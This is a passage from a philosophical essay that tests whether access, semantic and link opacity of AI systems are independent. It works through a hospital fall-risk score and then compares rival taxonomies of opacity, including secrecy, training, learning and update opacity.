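A clinician responsible for preventing falls on a hospital ward receives a score that estimates each patient's chance of falling during their stay. The score uses three facts, each counted as 1 if true and 0 if false: the patient takes sedatives (S), the patient's blood pressure drops on standing (B), and a nurse checks on the patient every hour (C). The clinician wants to use the score to choose measures against falls and to defend her choices to colleagues, so she has to know how the score produces its estimates, what its variables stand for, and whether each measure would help.

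### A hospital score with three switches

In one version of the score, the weights come from causal evidence, mainly randomised trials:

risk in per cent = 9 + 5S + 5B − 3C

A patient who takes sedatives, has normal blood pressure and gets no hourly checks has a risk of 9 + 5 = 14 per cent. Hourly checks would reduce it to 11. In the other version, the weights come from the ward's past records:

risk in per cent = 6 + 5S + 5B + 3C

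This version puts the same patient at 11 per cent without checks and 14 per cent with them.

The sign changes because nurses mostly check on frail patients, and neither version includes frailty. Suppose frailty adds 10 points to a patient's risk, and 80 per cent of checked patients are frail, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Frailty then adds an average of 8 points among checked patients and 2 points among the others, a difference of 6. The checks take away 3 points, so the risk of falling is still 3 points higher for checked patients. The constants assume a 4 per cent risk for a patient who has none of these problems and gets no checks. Adding the average of 2 points for frailty among unchecked patients gives 6. If nurses check half of all patients, half of all patients are frail, so frailty adds an average of 5 points across the ward, which gives 9. Sedatives and low blood pressure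 are unrelated to frailty and to the checks in this example, so their weights are the same in both versions.

The version based on past records predicts better as long as nurses keep choosing whom to check in the same way. But the clinician cannot learn from it what effect the checks have.

The hospital can also publish or seal the constant and the weights, and it can label the variables by name or as V1, V2 and V3. If the weights come from causal evidence, the screen shows a plain-English statement that sedatives and low blood pressure raise the risk of falling and hourly checks lower it. If they come from past records, the screen shows a warning that the weights only describe past patients.

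The clinician and her purpose stay the same throughout, and the time is always the morning the score arrives, before she has compared it with patients she knows.

| Weights | Variables | Source of weights | Forms of opacity | What the clinician can and cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Named | Causal evidence | None | She can recompute every estimate, explain it and choose measures that help. |
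| Published | Named | Past records | Link | She can recompute and explain every estimate but cannot tell whether checks prevent falls. |
| Published | Coded | Causal evidence | Semantic (contested) | She can recompute every estimate and knows that checks help, but cannot say whether V1 or V2 stands for sedatives. |
| Published | Coded | Past records | Semantic and link | She can recompute every estimate but cannot say what went into it or what would prevent falls. |
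| Sealed | Named | Causal evidence | Access (contested) | She knows which facts the score uses and that checks help, but cannot recompute or correct an estimate. |
| Sealed | Named | Past records | Access and link | She knows which facts the score uses, but not how it combines them or whether checks help. |
| Sealed | Coded | Causal evidence | Access and semantic (contested) | She knows that checks help, but cannot recompute an estimate or say what V1, V2 and V3 stand for. |
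| Sealed | Coded | Past records | All three | She can read an estimate off the screen but cannot check it, interpret its inputs or learn from it how to prevent falls. |

### The cases that depend on one sentence

All three contested cases depend on the sentence on the screen. Without it, the clinician would learn from the published, coded score that changing V3 from 0 to 1 lowers the risk by 3 points, but not what to do on the ward. From the sealed, named score she would learn that researchers have studied hourly checks, but not whether they help. From the sealed, coded score she would learn nothing about what causes falls. All three would be link-opaque, and only five of the eight combinations would remain. In those five, every combination with access or semantic opacity also has link opacity. The formula on its own would therefore support the opposite of what Facchini and Termine claim.

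Whether the sentence counts depends on whether we are judging the whole system or only the learned model. Facchini and Termine define link opacity by what a system conveys, and the sentence is part of the system. But it is not part of the learned model, which is what the seal and the codes conceal. A critic could object that the sealed, coded, causal score combines judgments about two different parts, an unreadable formula and a readable screen.

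We can answer this objection by judging the whole system for all three forms of opacity, and counting it as opaque in a given way if the clinician lacks anything of that kind that she needs. She needs the weights and the meanings of the codes to defend an estimate, and she has neither. She also needs to know whether measures would help before she chooses them, and she can learn that from the sentence. The whole system then does have this combination, although no single part of it does.

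The sentence must not be too informative either. If it said that checks lower the risk by 3 points, it would disclose one of the sealed weights, because in a score this simple the size of an effect is the weight. A clinician who needs the sizes of the effects could not learn them without also learning the weights. With a neural network, she could learn the same effects without being able to work out the parameters, because many different sets of parameters would produce those effects. The effects belong to the functional specification, which describes what the system computes, while the parameters belong to a lower level of abstraction. For a clinician who needs the sizes, then, the two sealed causal cases require a system in which the higher level does not reveal the lower one.

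The published, coded, causal case doesn't need the sentence if the clinician can administer V3 without knowing what it is. In a blinded drug trial, for example, doctors hand out tablets from coded packets. If V3 were such a tablet, the clinician could see from the formula that giving it lowers the risk, and she could act on this without knowing what the tablet contained. She would know how to control falls, but not why the method works. The code would also have some meaning for her, since she would know which packet it referred to.

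### Whether two kinds of transparency guarantee the third

A clinician may be able to trace and interpret the score without learning from it what causes falls, as with the published, named score from past records. She may also be able to interpret it and have learned the causes, but be unable to trace it, as with the sealed, named, causal score. It is harder to say whether she could trace the score and learn the causes from it without knowing what its variables mean.

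Suppose she has the formula 9 + 5V1 + 5V2 − 3V3 and the sentence on the screen. She can work out that V3 stands for hourly checks, because only V3 has a negative weight and only checks lower the risk. She needs both the formula and the sentence to do this. But she cannot work out which of V1 and V2 stands for sedatives. Their weights are equal, so swapping them changes no estimate, and even knowing the exact size of each effect would not help. If a patient has V1 = 1 and V2 = 0, the clinician cannot tell from the score whether to reduce the sedatives or treat the blood pressure.

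The named and coded versions of this score are therefore a Padoa pair. Clinicians using either version have the same access and learn the same causes, but only those with the named version know what V1 means. So no definition of semantic opacity in terms of access and link opacity can be right about both versions. The example depends on the weights being equal, because if they were 6 and 4 and the screen gave the size of each effect, the clinician could decode every variable.

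Greif gives a reason why she could know all the workings and still lack the meaning. He compares a model's computational elements to the letters of an alphabet, which carry no meaning individually. The same elements can make up very different models, and different elements can carry out the same higher-level operation, so she could know every element without knowing what the model represents. But if she also knew every connection between the score and the world, she would know that V1 is 1 for exactly those patients whose records list a sedative, because the computer copies it from there. It is hard to see what she would still be missing, unless meaning depends on something other than internal role and connections with the world.

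Complete knowledge of this kind probably guarantees knowing the meaning. But link transparency requires much less. It doesn't cover the connection between V1 and a line in a patient's record, because that connection is not a cause of falls. If we widened link opacity to include such connections, access and link transparency together would guarantee semantic transparency, and the three forms would no longer be independent.

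### One relation with different things missing

Someone who thinks opacity is a single property could accept all eight cases and argue that they differ only in what the clinician doesn't know. On Zednik's reading of Humphreys's definition, the relevant elements that a person doesn't know may be physical structures, mathematical states or reasons. A teller may not know that she has to enter the year of birth before the month and day, a back-office employee may not know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk, and an engineer may be unable to find the variables between input and output. All three lack knowledge they need for their jobs. Access, semantic and link opacity would likewise be one relation between a person and a system, differing only in whether the person doesn't know the weights, the meanings or the causes.

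The three kinds of opacity can be instances of one relation and still be independent. Allergies to nuts, pollen and penicillin are all the same relation between a person's immune system and a substance, and someone can have any combination of them. But a shared relation doesn't guarantee independence. Not knowing the total of a bill and not knowing the price of an item on it are both gaps in knowledge, yet anyone who can add and knows every price also knows the total. Whether gaps are independent depends on how the missing things are connected, which a general definition of opacity doesn't specify.

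Link opacity also fits the general relation less well than the other two forms do. Zednik points out that many stakeholders need to look at a system's environment instead of inside the system. He gives the probably apocryphal example of a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. Highlighting the pixels it relied on would probably have shown clouds instead of tanks. The clinician with the published, named score from past records already has this kind of explanation. She knows that the score relies on hourly checks, and that checked patients do fall more often. She still does not know whether checks prevent falls, because checked patients fall more often partly due to frailty, which is not an element of the score. To include her problem, the relation has to cover elements of whatever she is using the system to understand, as well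 as elements of the system. We can define opacity that way, but the term then means either of two kinds of ignorance.

Beisbart unifies opacity differently, calling a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He objects to definitions that single out one source of difficulty, such as the number of steps, because people struggle with computer simulations for several reasons. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next without grasping that the earlier value helps to explain the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

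This account is broader than Humphreys's in one way, because Susan's problem counts as opacity even though she knows every step. But it leaves out most of what distinguishes the eight cases. Beisbart considers scientists who already know a simulation's variables, its model and how the program implements it, so sealed weights and coded names make no difference. He also sets aside how people use a simulation to understand its target, which is what link opacity is about. Anyone in the position he describes would immediately understand a sum of four terms, so none of the eight versions of the hospital score is opaque by his definition.

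His own terms separate the things a unified account would have to combine. In an example from climate science, the output of a simulation is the number 0.44. The outcome is that the sea level in the model rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The result is what scientists conclude about the real sea. Someone who cannot get from the output to the outcome lacks an interpretation of the number. If they can get that far but cannot reach a result, they lack a connection between the model and the world.

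### Replacing the word with a list

One could also stop looking for a common property and list what people do not know. Müller doubts that a single theory can deal with every question about opacity, and complains that discussions of the black box neglect to whom a system is opaque and to what extent. Once we have answered these questions for the clinician, the word "opaque" seems to add nothing. She does not know the weights, which variable stands for sedatives, or whether checks help, and saying so is more precise than calling the score opaque.

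A list works for three variables, but nobody could list everything they do not know about a network with billions of parameters. People need to group the gaps, and Facchini and Termine's three forms are useful groups because they often call for different remedies. The hospital can publish the weights, name the variables or run a trial of hourly checks, and none of these would replace the others. Someone who prefers lists could accept this and sort the items under three headings. Whether to call all three headings "opacity" is then a question of wording that does not affect their independence.

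### Whether opacity belongs to the system

The hospital score gives a reason to treat opacity as what Greif calls a person's epistemic situation rather than a property of the system. Sealing the weights does not change the formula, and replacing names with codes does not change any calculation. If opacity were a property of the calculation, the published and sealed versions would be equally opaque, and so would the named and coded versions. Only the source of the weights would make a difference, leaving two distinct cases instead of eight.

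Even link opacity varies with the person. Suppose an epidemiologist sees the weight of +3 for hourly checks and already knows how much frailty adds to the risk and how many checked and unchecked patients are frail. She can subtract the 6 points due to frailty to get the true effect, −3. The score from past records therefore gives her part of a causal answer, while the clinician cannot get any causal answer from the same number.

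The system still matters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2026 paper on military uses of AI, follows Burrell in tying opacity to both systems and users. It argues that machine-learning systems with large training sets are at least very opaque in practice, because they have so many weights and connections, and often opaque in principle too. The epidemiologist likewise needs a score whose weight for checks she can see. If the hospital sealed the score, her knowledge of frailty would not be enough.

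### Degrees and thresholds

The table treats each form of opacity as either present or absent, but the clinician could make the sealed, named, causal score less opaque within a day. If she knows that it is a weighted sum, she needs only its estimates for four patients: one with none of the three features (9 per cent), one with only sedatives (14), one with only low blood pressure (14) and one with only hourly checks (6). The first estimate is the constant, and subtracting it from each of the others gives one weight.

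For reasons like this, San Pedro treats opacity as a matter of degree. The clinician can learn all four of the score's numbers, but some ignorance will always remain where Humphreys's essential opacity applies.

Suppose she has seen only the patient with no features and the one who gets hourly checks. She then knows the constant and the weight for checks but not the other two weights. On Humphreys's definition the score is still opaque to her, because one unknown element is enough. Beisbart instead calls something opaque without qualification if it is more opaque than a standard that depends on the context. If she only had to defend the ward's use of hourly checks, the score might not be more opaque to her than that standard allows.

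Time can matter as much as information. *Update Opacity* describes a clinician who has the documentation for an updated system but no realistic chance to read it during acute care. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber defines a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps in time. A score with three variables takes seconds to recompute, but in an emergency a published score with three hundred variables might be as access-opaque as an unpublished one.

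The choice of threshold also determines how many of the eight combinations are possible. All eight are possible if one missing element is enough for opacity and the sentence on the screen counts. If a system is semantically opaque only when the clinician cannot interpret any of it, including that sentence, the two coded causal scores are ruled out, because she cannot learn about causes from a system she cannot interpret at all. Six combinations then remain. If link transparency also requires her to learn the mechanism, such as whether checks work because nurses help patients to the bathroom, every version of the score is link-opaque and only four combinations remain.

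The three forms of opacity do not give us a single scale on which to place every system, so the fact that opacity comes in degrees does not show that it is one property. We can safely call one version of the score more opaque than another if it has every form of opacity that the other has and at least one more. This rule ranks 19 of the 28 possible pairs of versions. It does not rank the other nine, such as the pair in which one version has only access opacity and the other has only semantic opacity.

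We could rank those nine by how hard it would be for the clinician to find out what she doesn't know. She might get the names of the variables with one email, the weights after a month of negotiation and the effect of hourly checks only after a two-year trial. But this order depends on her circumstances. If the developer had already run the trial and would share the results, she might learn the effect of the checks long before the weights.

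## Other ways of dividing opacity, put to the same test

Philosophers and computer scientists have divided opacity in other ways. Some divisions sort it by what a person doesn't know, as Facchini and Termine's does, and others by why she doesn't know it. In the hospital example, the clinician's ignorance of the weights is a form of opacity, and the hospital's decision to seal them is its source.

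Independent sources of opacity can produce the same form of opacity, so showing that secrecy can occur without complexity does not show that access opacity can occur without semantic opacity. A single source can also produce two independent forms.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Burrell's 2016 division is the best known. It separates three kinds of opacity by their source: secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale at which algorithms operate. Facchini and Termine treat all three sources as causes of access opacity.

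COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, illustrates how secrecy can occur without scale. Doboszewski and Elder, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, report that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Outsiders cannot verify this while the program stays secret, but even if COMPAS turned out to be complicated, the distinction would hold, because a company could keep a simple formula secret. Scale occurs without secrecy when a developer publishes a network with billions of parameters, and illiteracy occurs alone when someone who cannot read formulas receives a short one.

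Illiteracy and scale are harder to tell apart, because in both cases understanding the system requires abilities the person lacks. If scale means complexity that even trained experts cannot grasp, more training would not help anyone understand such a system. Both conditions can still hold at once, when an untrained person faces such a system, but her lack of training is then not what prevents her from understanding it.

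### Eight sources, with link opacity left out

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to eight sources. Two are architectural: complexity and foreign representation, where a system stores information in a way, or with content, that people do not share. Three are analytical: missing skills and background knowledge, missing tools, and a lack of resources such as time or computing power. The other three are socio-technical: dependence on other experts, lost knowledge and intentional concealment.

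These eight are not all independent. Many companies still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, and the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring. Once nobody understands such a program, the people who maintain it also lack the necessary background knowledge, as Mann and colleagues acknowledge. Despite this overlap, they have a practical reason to list lost knowledge separately, because their list is of remedies and companies can prevent this loss by documenting their systems and training successors.

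Their treatment of link opacity conflicts more directly with Facchini and Termine's claim. Mann and colleagues leave it off their list because they regard it as a result of complexity combined with foreign representation. If it always were, no simple model with familiar variables could be link-opaque. The hospital score from past records is a counterexample, because it has four numbers and three plainly named variables, yet the clinician cannot learn from it whether hourly checks prevent falls.

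Mann and colleagues may mean something narrower by link opacity. Their example is uncertainty about which parts of a model represent which parts of the world, which is closer to semantic opacity. Complexity and foreign representation could well explain that uncertainty. But one remedy they suggest is learning more about the target phenomenon, which changes neither the system's complexity nor its representations. So even on their account, part of the problem has another cause.

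### Who cannot know, and whether anyone could

Müller sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could acquire it. In shallow opacity, the people affected by a decision do not know how the system reached it, but the institution that uses the system could find out. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, the experts cannot know.

Some of these kinds imply or exclude others. Deep opacity about a question implies standard opacity about it, because experts do not know what they cannot know. Shallow opacity requires that the institution could find the answer, which rules out deep opacity.

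Müller's examples of deep opacity seem to escape this because they are about a different question. He is concerned with privacy and asks what information people could derive from a data set. Analysts can find out what a particular method reveals about a particular data set, but not what future methods will reveal or what will emerge when someone combines the data with another set.

Suppose a clinic publishes a table of its patients' nationalities and diagnoses, without names. Anyone can read the table, and no machine learning is involved. But if a neighbour knows that only one Icelander lives in the town, she can find his diagnosis in the table. The clinic could not have listed in advance every outside fact that might identify somebody. The table is therefore deeply opaque about what it may reveal, even though how it works is not opaque at all. These two verdicts answer different questions,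 so they don't make deep opacity independent of standard opacity. For any single question, deep opacity still entails standard opacity.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three forms according to what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of how the code ran on particular hardware and data.

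Someone can know the algorithm and the code without knowing enough about a particular run to explain its result. For example, a program that adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ should return 1. But computers usually keep only about 16 significant digits, so a machine that starts with 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds the sum to 10¹⁶ and returns 0. It returns 1 if it adds 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶ first. Hardware that splits a long sum among several processors may change the order from one run to the next, and a scientist who doesn't know the order can't explain why she got 1 yesterday and 0 today.

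The opposite case is less clear. A programmer who maintains old software may know what each line does without knowing what algorithm the whole program follows. On Creel's definition she lacks structural transparency, because knowing how code realises an algorithm requires knowing the algorithm. If knowing how the code ran similarly requires knowing the code, each kind of transparency requires the one before it. Only four of the eight combinations are then possible: none of the three, functional alone, functional and structural, and all three.

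All eight become possible if structural transparency only requires being able to read the code, and run transparency only requires a record of what the machine did. A technician could then have the complete record of a run without knowing the code or the algorithm. Whether Creel's forms are independent depends on whether we define them through one another. Facchini and Termine avoid this particular problem because their definition of semantic opacity does not mention access. They also object that Creel considers only a system's inner structure and functioning, and leaves out matters such as the quality and format of the information the system learns.

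### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge's 2022 division does cover information. He distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a deep network changes the function it computes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity, and that it makes deep networks opaque in a way that computer simulations are not.

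Scientists build a simulation from assumptions about its target, so they know what its quantities stand for even when they cannot follow its steps. By contrast, nobody decides beforehand what a deep network's parameters stand for. An observer could follow every adjustment to them and still have to work out what the network has learned from the data. Boge thinks this can open an unprecedented gap between discovering something and explaining it.

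The two auditors of the coded card-fraud model become a Padoa pair for his claim if they watch a small network train on the same data and note every parameter after every step. Both then know the same things about how the network learned, but only the auditor who has the input names can say that it learned to flag a burst of purchases from a new account. Conversely, someone who receives the finished network with named inputs and no record of its training may be able to say what it has learned but not how.

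What-opacity is therefore close to semantic opacity, although it may also include not knowing which pattern in the world makes the network successful. Boge claims that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, but Søgaard doubts this. If it means being unable to say why a model gives its outputs, other learning methods have it too, such as ensembles that combine many models. This objection is about which systems have what-opacity, so it doesn't affect the argument against reducing what-opacity to how-opacity.

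### Adding one feature at a time

Søgaard examines two forms of opacity together with their sources. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say why it gives its outputs, and training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. He compares these with two ways in which a doctor may justify a diagnosis of cancer. She can point to a patch on the X-ray, or she can say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients.

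His test, which adds a suspected source of opacity to a transparent model, covers five common features of deep networks and both forms of opacity. Removing a feature from a network instead would not help, because the network's opacity may have several sources. If a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

His transparent models are small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines these frequencies to estimate a new case's class.

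| Feature | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? | Søgaard's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can take in a million frequencies at once, but each one is still easy to compute from the data. |
| Continuity: values vary smoothly | No | No | Naive Bayes already uses continuous values. |
| Nonlinearity: outputs need not change in proportion to inputs | No | No | Decision trees are already nonlinear. |
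| Instrumentality: parameters lack a defined meaning | No | No | Small models with compound or hidden variables remain easy to understand. |
| Incrementality: the model learns from small batches in sequence | No | Yes, if the order affects the result | Explaining the parameters requires knowing the order of the data. |

A chain of two nonlinear steps can still be easy to follow, as an example from Søgaard shows. Let f(x) be 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise. Let g(x) be 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise. The result is x up to 15, then 4x + 3 up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Longer chains become hard to follow, but he attributes this to their length, which is a matter of size.

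Another objection is that the features may cause opacity only in combination. Adding them one at a time would not reveal this, just as comparing properties in pairs can miss a connection among three. Søgaard answers that small online random forests (groups of decision trees that learn from data as it arrives) are both instrumental and incremental but not inference-opaque. He also notes that some deep networks lack nonlinear functions and others use only binary parameters. These examples address some combinations but not all.

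His two forms easily pass the test of independence. A small naive Bayes classifier has neither, and one with a million frequencies has only inference-opacity. A network with two parameters and no record of the order of its training data has only training-opacity. A large deep network usually has both.

By contrast, the philosopher John Zerilli's division fails the test because its two properties cannot occur in all four combinations. He calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only step by step. Every fathomable model is therefore intelligible. Søgaard objects instead that Zerilli makes intelligibility depend on linearity. A rule that outputs "confident" when a small model's estimated probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to understand.

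### An identical network that nobody trained

Søgaard also argues directly that inference-opacity does not depend on a network's training history. Suppose network A reaches its final parameters after training on N examples. Because training starts from random parameters, network B could, by luck, have had exactly the same parameters before it saw any data. A and B must then be equally inference-opaque, although only A has been trained.

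The coincidence is extremely unlikely. If a program picks each of the loan assessor's 501 parameters at random from 2³² equally likely values, the chance of getting one particular set is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰³², a number with more than 4,800 digits. But the argument only requires the coincidence to be possible.

This has the form of Padoa's method. A and B are identical once finished but have different histories, so no definition of a network's history in terms of its finished state can be correct for both. They can also differ in training-opacity. Suppose an expert knows B's parameters came straight from the random draw, and nobody recorded the order of A's examples. She can then say where B's parameters came from but not how the data produced A's, although the two networks are equally inference-opaque to her. Training-opacity therefore can't be defined in terms of inference-opacity.

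Proving the converse requires a different pair of models, alike in training-opacity but not in inference-opacity. The small and the large naive Bayes classifier are such a pair, because experts can explain how both got their parameters but can grasp only the small one.

The most doubtful step is the assumption that A and B must be equally inference-opaque. Suppose both networks predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Someone who knows that A learned from hospitals that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care can explain why A does this. No such explanation exists for B, whose parameters arose by coincidence. Søgaard can set this aside because he defines inference-opacity by what experts can say "upon inspection" of the network, and inspection reveals the same things about A and B. But the independence then depends partly on the phrase "upon inspection". If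 experts could also use what they know about the data, the training history would sometimes affect how well they could explain a network's outputs.

### When a full record of training is not enough

A small example shows why the order of the data matters. Suppose a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, gives each loan applicant a score of w₁ × income + w₂ × savings, with both quantities measured as differences from the average. It predicts that the applicant will repay if the score is above zero. Both weights start at zero, and whenever the perceptron fails to predict that a borrower repaid, it adds that borrower's values to the weights. The training data contain two borrowers who both repaid, with values (2, 1) and (1, 2).

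| Borrower seen first | Final weights | Score of a new applicant with values (1, −1) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | Will repay |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | Will not repay |

In each case the other borrower changes nothing, because the perceptron already gives them a score of 4. Changing the order of the data reverses the prediction about the new applicant.

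Anyone with a record of the order can redo this calculation, so the perceptron is not training-opaque to them. Søgaard's own example of a tiny training-opaque network depends on the developers not having kept the order of the data, and he later says that the events of training are inaccessible only without the training history. Order-sensitive training therefore makes a network training-opaque only if the record is also missing or too long for anyone to follow. The record is usually too long. For n parameters and m batches of data, Søgaard estimates that a summary has to cover at least m × n² interactions, which comes to about 251 million for the loan assessor and 1,000 batches.

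Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that complete access to the training process would not remove learning opacity. They define this as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training, and of the phenomena that result. One is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Another is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its data and still predicts well. Designers can observe everything that happens in training, yet researchers have had to work hard to explain these phenomena.

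Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature, treating the weights as the system's state, the learning algorithm as the rule for changing that state, and the training data as the environment. In their account, training shares three properties that make such systems hard to understand. It is sensitive to the initial weights, it is sensitive to the data, and it involves feedback, since each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced. Networks could not learn in the same way without these properties, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

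A single weight w can illustrate sensitivity to the starting point. Suppose the error is (w² − 1)², which is zero when w is 1 or −1, and each step of training replaces w with w − 0.4w(w² − 1). If w starts at 0.001, it grows by about 40 per cent a step at first and eventually settles at 1, but if it starts at −0.001, it settles at −1. The outcome depends on a tiny difference at the start, yet anyone who knows the starting value can understand the process. By Søgaard's test, sensitivity to initial weights is therefore not sufficient for learning opacity. This is compatible with Stein and Raidl's argument, which claims only that each property contributes to learning opacity.

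Stein and Raidl also say that learning opacity is "not merely a matter of limited access". This is compatible with treating it as access opacity, because they use "access" in a weaker sense than Facchini and Termine do. For Stein and Raidl, designers have full access if nothing about the training process is hidden from them. Facchini and Termine also require designers to know what role each relevant element plays. A designer who can look up every weight at every step, but cannot say what led the network to generalise, lacks access in Facchini and Termine's sense, so learning opacity is access opacity of the training engine.

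### Two transparent versions and an opaque change

Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot, upon inspection, say why an updated model gives a different output for the same input. *Update Opacity*, which Hatherley wrote with Andrea Ferrario, classes this as access opacity over time. If that is right, update opacity is not independent of access opacity, because it never occurs without it. Access opacity can occur without update opacity, in a system that nobody ever updates.

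The classification would be wrong if someone could have full access to both versions and still be unable to explain the change. Suppose a bank uses the perceptron with weights (2, 1) in spring, then retrains it on the same two borrowers in the other order and uses the weights (1, 2) in autumn. An applicant with values (1, −1) passes in spring and fails in autumn. A loan officer who has both formulas can say that the new version gives less weight to income and more to savings, and that this applicant has a high income and low savings. But she cannot say why the weights changed, and she might assume that the bank had new evidence about savings when it had only changed the order of the old evidence.

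Whether the change is opaque to her depends on what it takes to "say why". According to *Update Opacity*, a user must understand enough to identify the main basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it appropriately, but she does not need a complete causal explanation. If the officer only has to tell the applicant what made the difference, the two formulas are enough, so nothing is opaque when both versions are transparent. If she has to decide whether the new version deserves more trust than the old one, she also needs to know how the bank retrained it. In that case, she has access to the learned models but not to the training process. This is still access opacity, so the classification holds as long as "access" covers every part of the system.

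Other apparent counterexamples shift the time or the part of the system under discussion. If the bank deletes the spring formula and the officer forgets it, she has understood each version while it was in use but cannot compare them in autumn, because the spring version is by then access-opaque to her. The bank might also keep the weights (2, 1) and raise the passing score from 0 to 2, so that the applicant's score of 1 is no longer enough. Comparing the weights would reveal no difference, because only the passing score changed. *Update Opacity* therefore extends the notion to any change that can affect a model's outputs or how users should interpret them, including changes to data processing, thresholds and interfaces.

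"Over time" may be too narrow, because Hatherley also discusses copies of a system that come to differ because each site has its own data or update schedule. Two hospitals could then get different outputs for the same patient at the same time. A doctor who understands her own hospital's copy well enough to use it may still not know enough about the other copy to explain the difference. Update opacity therefore differs from other kinds of opacity mainly in why people need access, which is to compare two versions of a system.

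### Where the other divisions fit

It is easy to show that two notions are independent when they share little except a name. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish reflective transparency, which allows people to see into a technology, from transparency-in-use, which allows them to act through it without noticing it. They quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who calls this independence a "double dissociation". A person may understand exactly how a device works but be unable to use it smoothly because it is broken, or may use a device without thinking about it and have no idea what goes on inside.

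Andrada and colleagues further divide reflective transparency into three kinds. Information transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as its algorithms and training data. Material transparency concerns its hardware, energy use and the labour behind it. Transformational transparency concerns what a technology does to its users, such as how satellite navigation affects their ability to find their own way. A person may want to know how much energy a system consumes without wanting to explain its behaviour, interpret its contents or understand a phenomenon that it models. If she doesn't know, her ignorance is a kind of opacity other than access, semantic or link opacity.

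Such cases do not refute the claim of independence, since three properties can be independent even if there is a fourth. Facchini and Termine describe their taxonomy as partial. The other divisions test only part of their claim, because few include anything like link opacity. The clearest exception is Sullivan's distinction between internal and external opacity. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, internal opacity concerns whether people have correctly captured how a model works, and external opacity concerns whether the model is valid for the world outside it.

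| Category | Form or source | Closest to | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, technical illiteracy, scale | Sources | Access | Each can also cause semantic opacity. |
| Foreign representation | Source | Semantic | It is a feature of the system that causes the difficulty. |
| The other seven architectural, analytical and socio-technical sources | Sources | Access | Several can cause more than one form. |
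| Shallow and standard opacity | Neither: sorted by who lacks knowledge | Access | They do not specify which kind of knowledge is missing. |
| Deep opacity | Neither: sorted by whether anyone could know | None | It concerns what data might reveal in future. |
| Functional, structural and run opacity | Forms | Access | On a strict reading, they are not independent of one another. |
| How-opacity | Form | Access, to the training engine | It covers only how the network learns. |
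| What-opacity | Form | Semantic, and partly link | It may combine ignorance of meaning with ignorance of the world. |
| Inference-opacity | Form | Access | It becomes partly semantic if experts must say what the variables stand for. |
| Training-opacity | Form | Access, to the training sample and engine | It concerns only what experts can say. |
| Learning opacity | Form | Access, to the training engine | It can persist when nothing is hidden. |
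| Update opacity | Form | Access | It concerns the difference between two versions. |
| Internal opacity | Form | Access | It concerns whether an account of the model is correct. |
| External opacity | Form | Link | It concerns whether the model is valid, more than what it conveys. |
| Lack of information transparency | Form | Access | People may need the information to judge a system without wanting to explain it. |
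| Lack of material or transformational transparency | Forms | None | They concern resources, labour and effects on users. |
| Lack of transparency-in-use | Neither: a matter of attention | None | A user may notice a tool constantly and understand it perfectly. |

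## How one form of opacity brings about another in practice

Facchini and Termine claim that the three forms of opacity are independent, then describe three ways in which one can influence another. Limited access to a learned model may cause semantic opacity, because it can stop people from interpreting the model. It may also cause link opacity, because scientists who use AI to study a phenomenon usually get their information about it from the learned model. Semantic opacity may also cause link opacity, because scientists can't learn from information they can't interpret.

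They write that semantic opacity "causes link-opacity whenever" a person cannot clearly interpret the levels of abstraction relevant to understanding the phenomenon. "Whenever" suggests that semantic opacity is sufficient for link opacity. This seems to contradict their claim of independence, since they have just denied that any form is sufficient for another.

### Causes that are not sufficient

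In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie explained how something can be a cause without being sufficient or necessary for its effect. Suppose investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the house would not have burned down without flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an arsonist could have burned the house down. But the three circumstances were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

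We can apply this to opacity. Let L be link opacity, S semantic opacity, X the other circumstances that S needs in order to produce L, and Y every other way in which L can arise:

L ↔ (S ∧ X) ∨ Y

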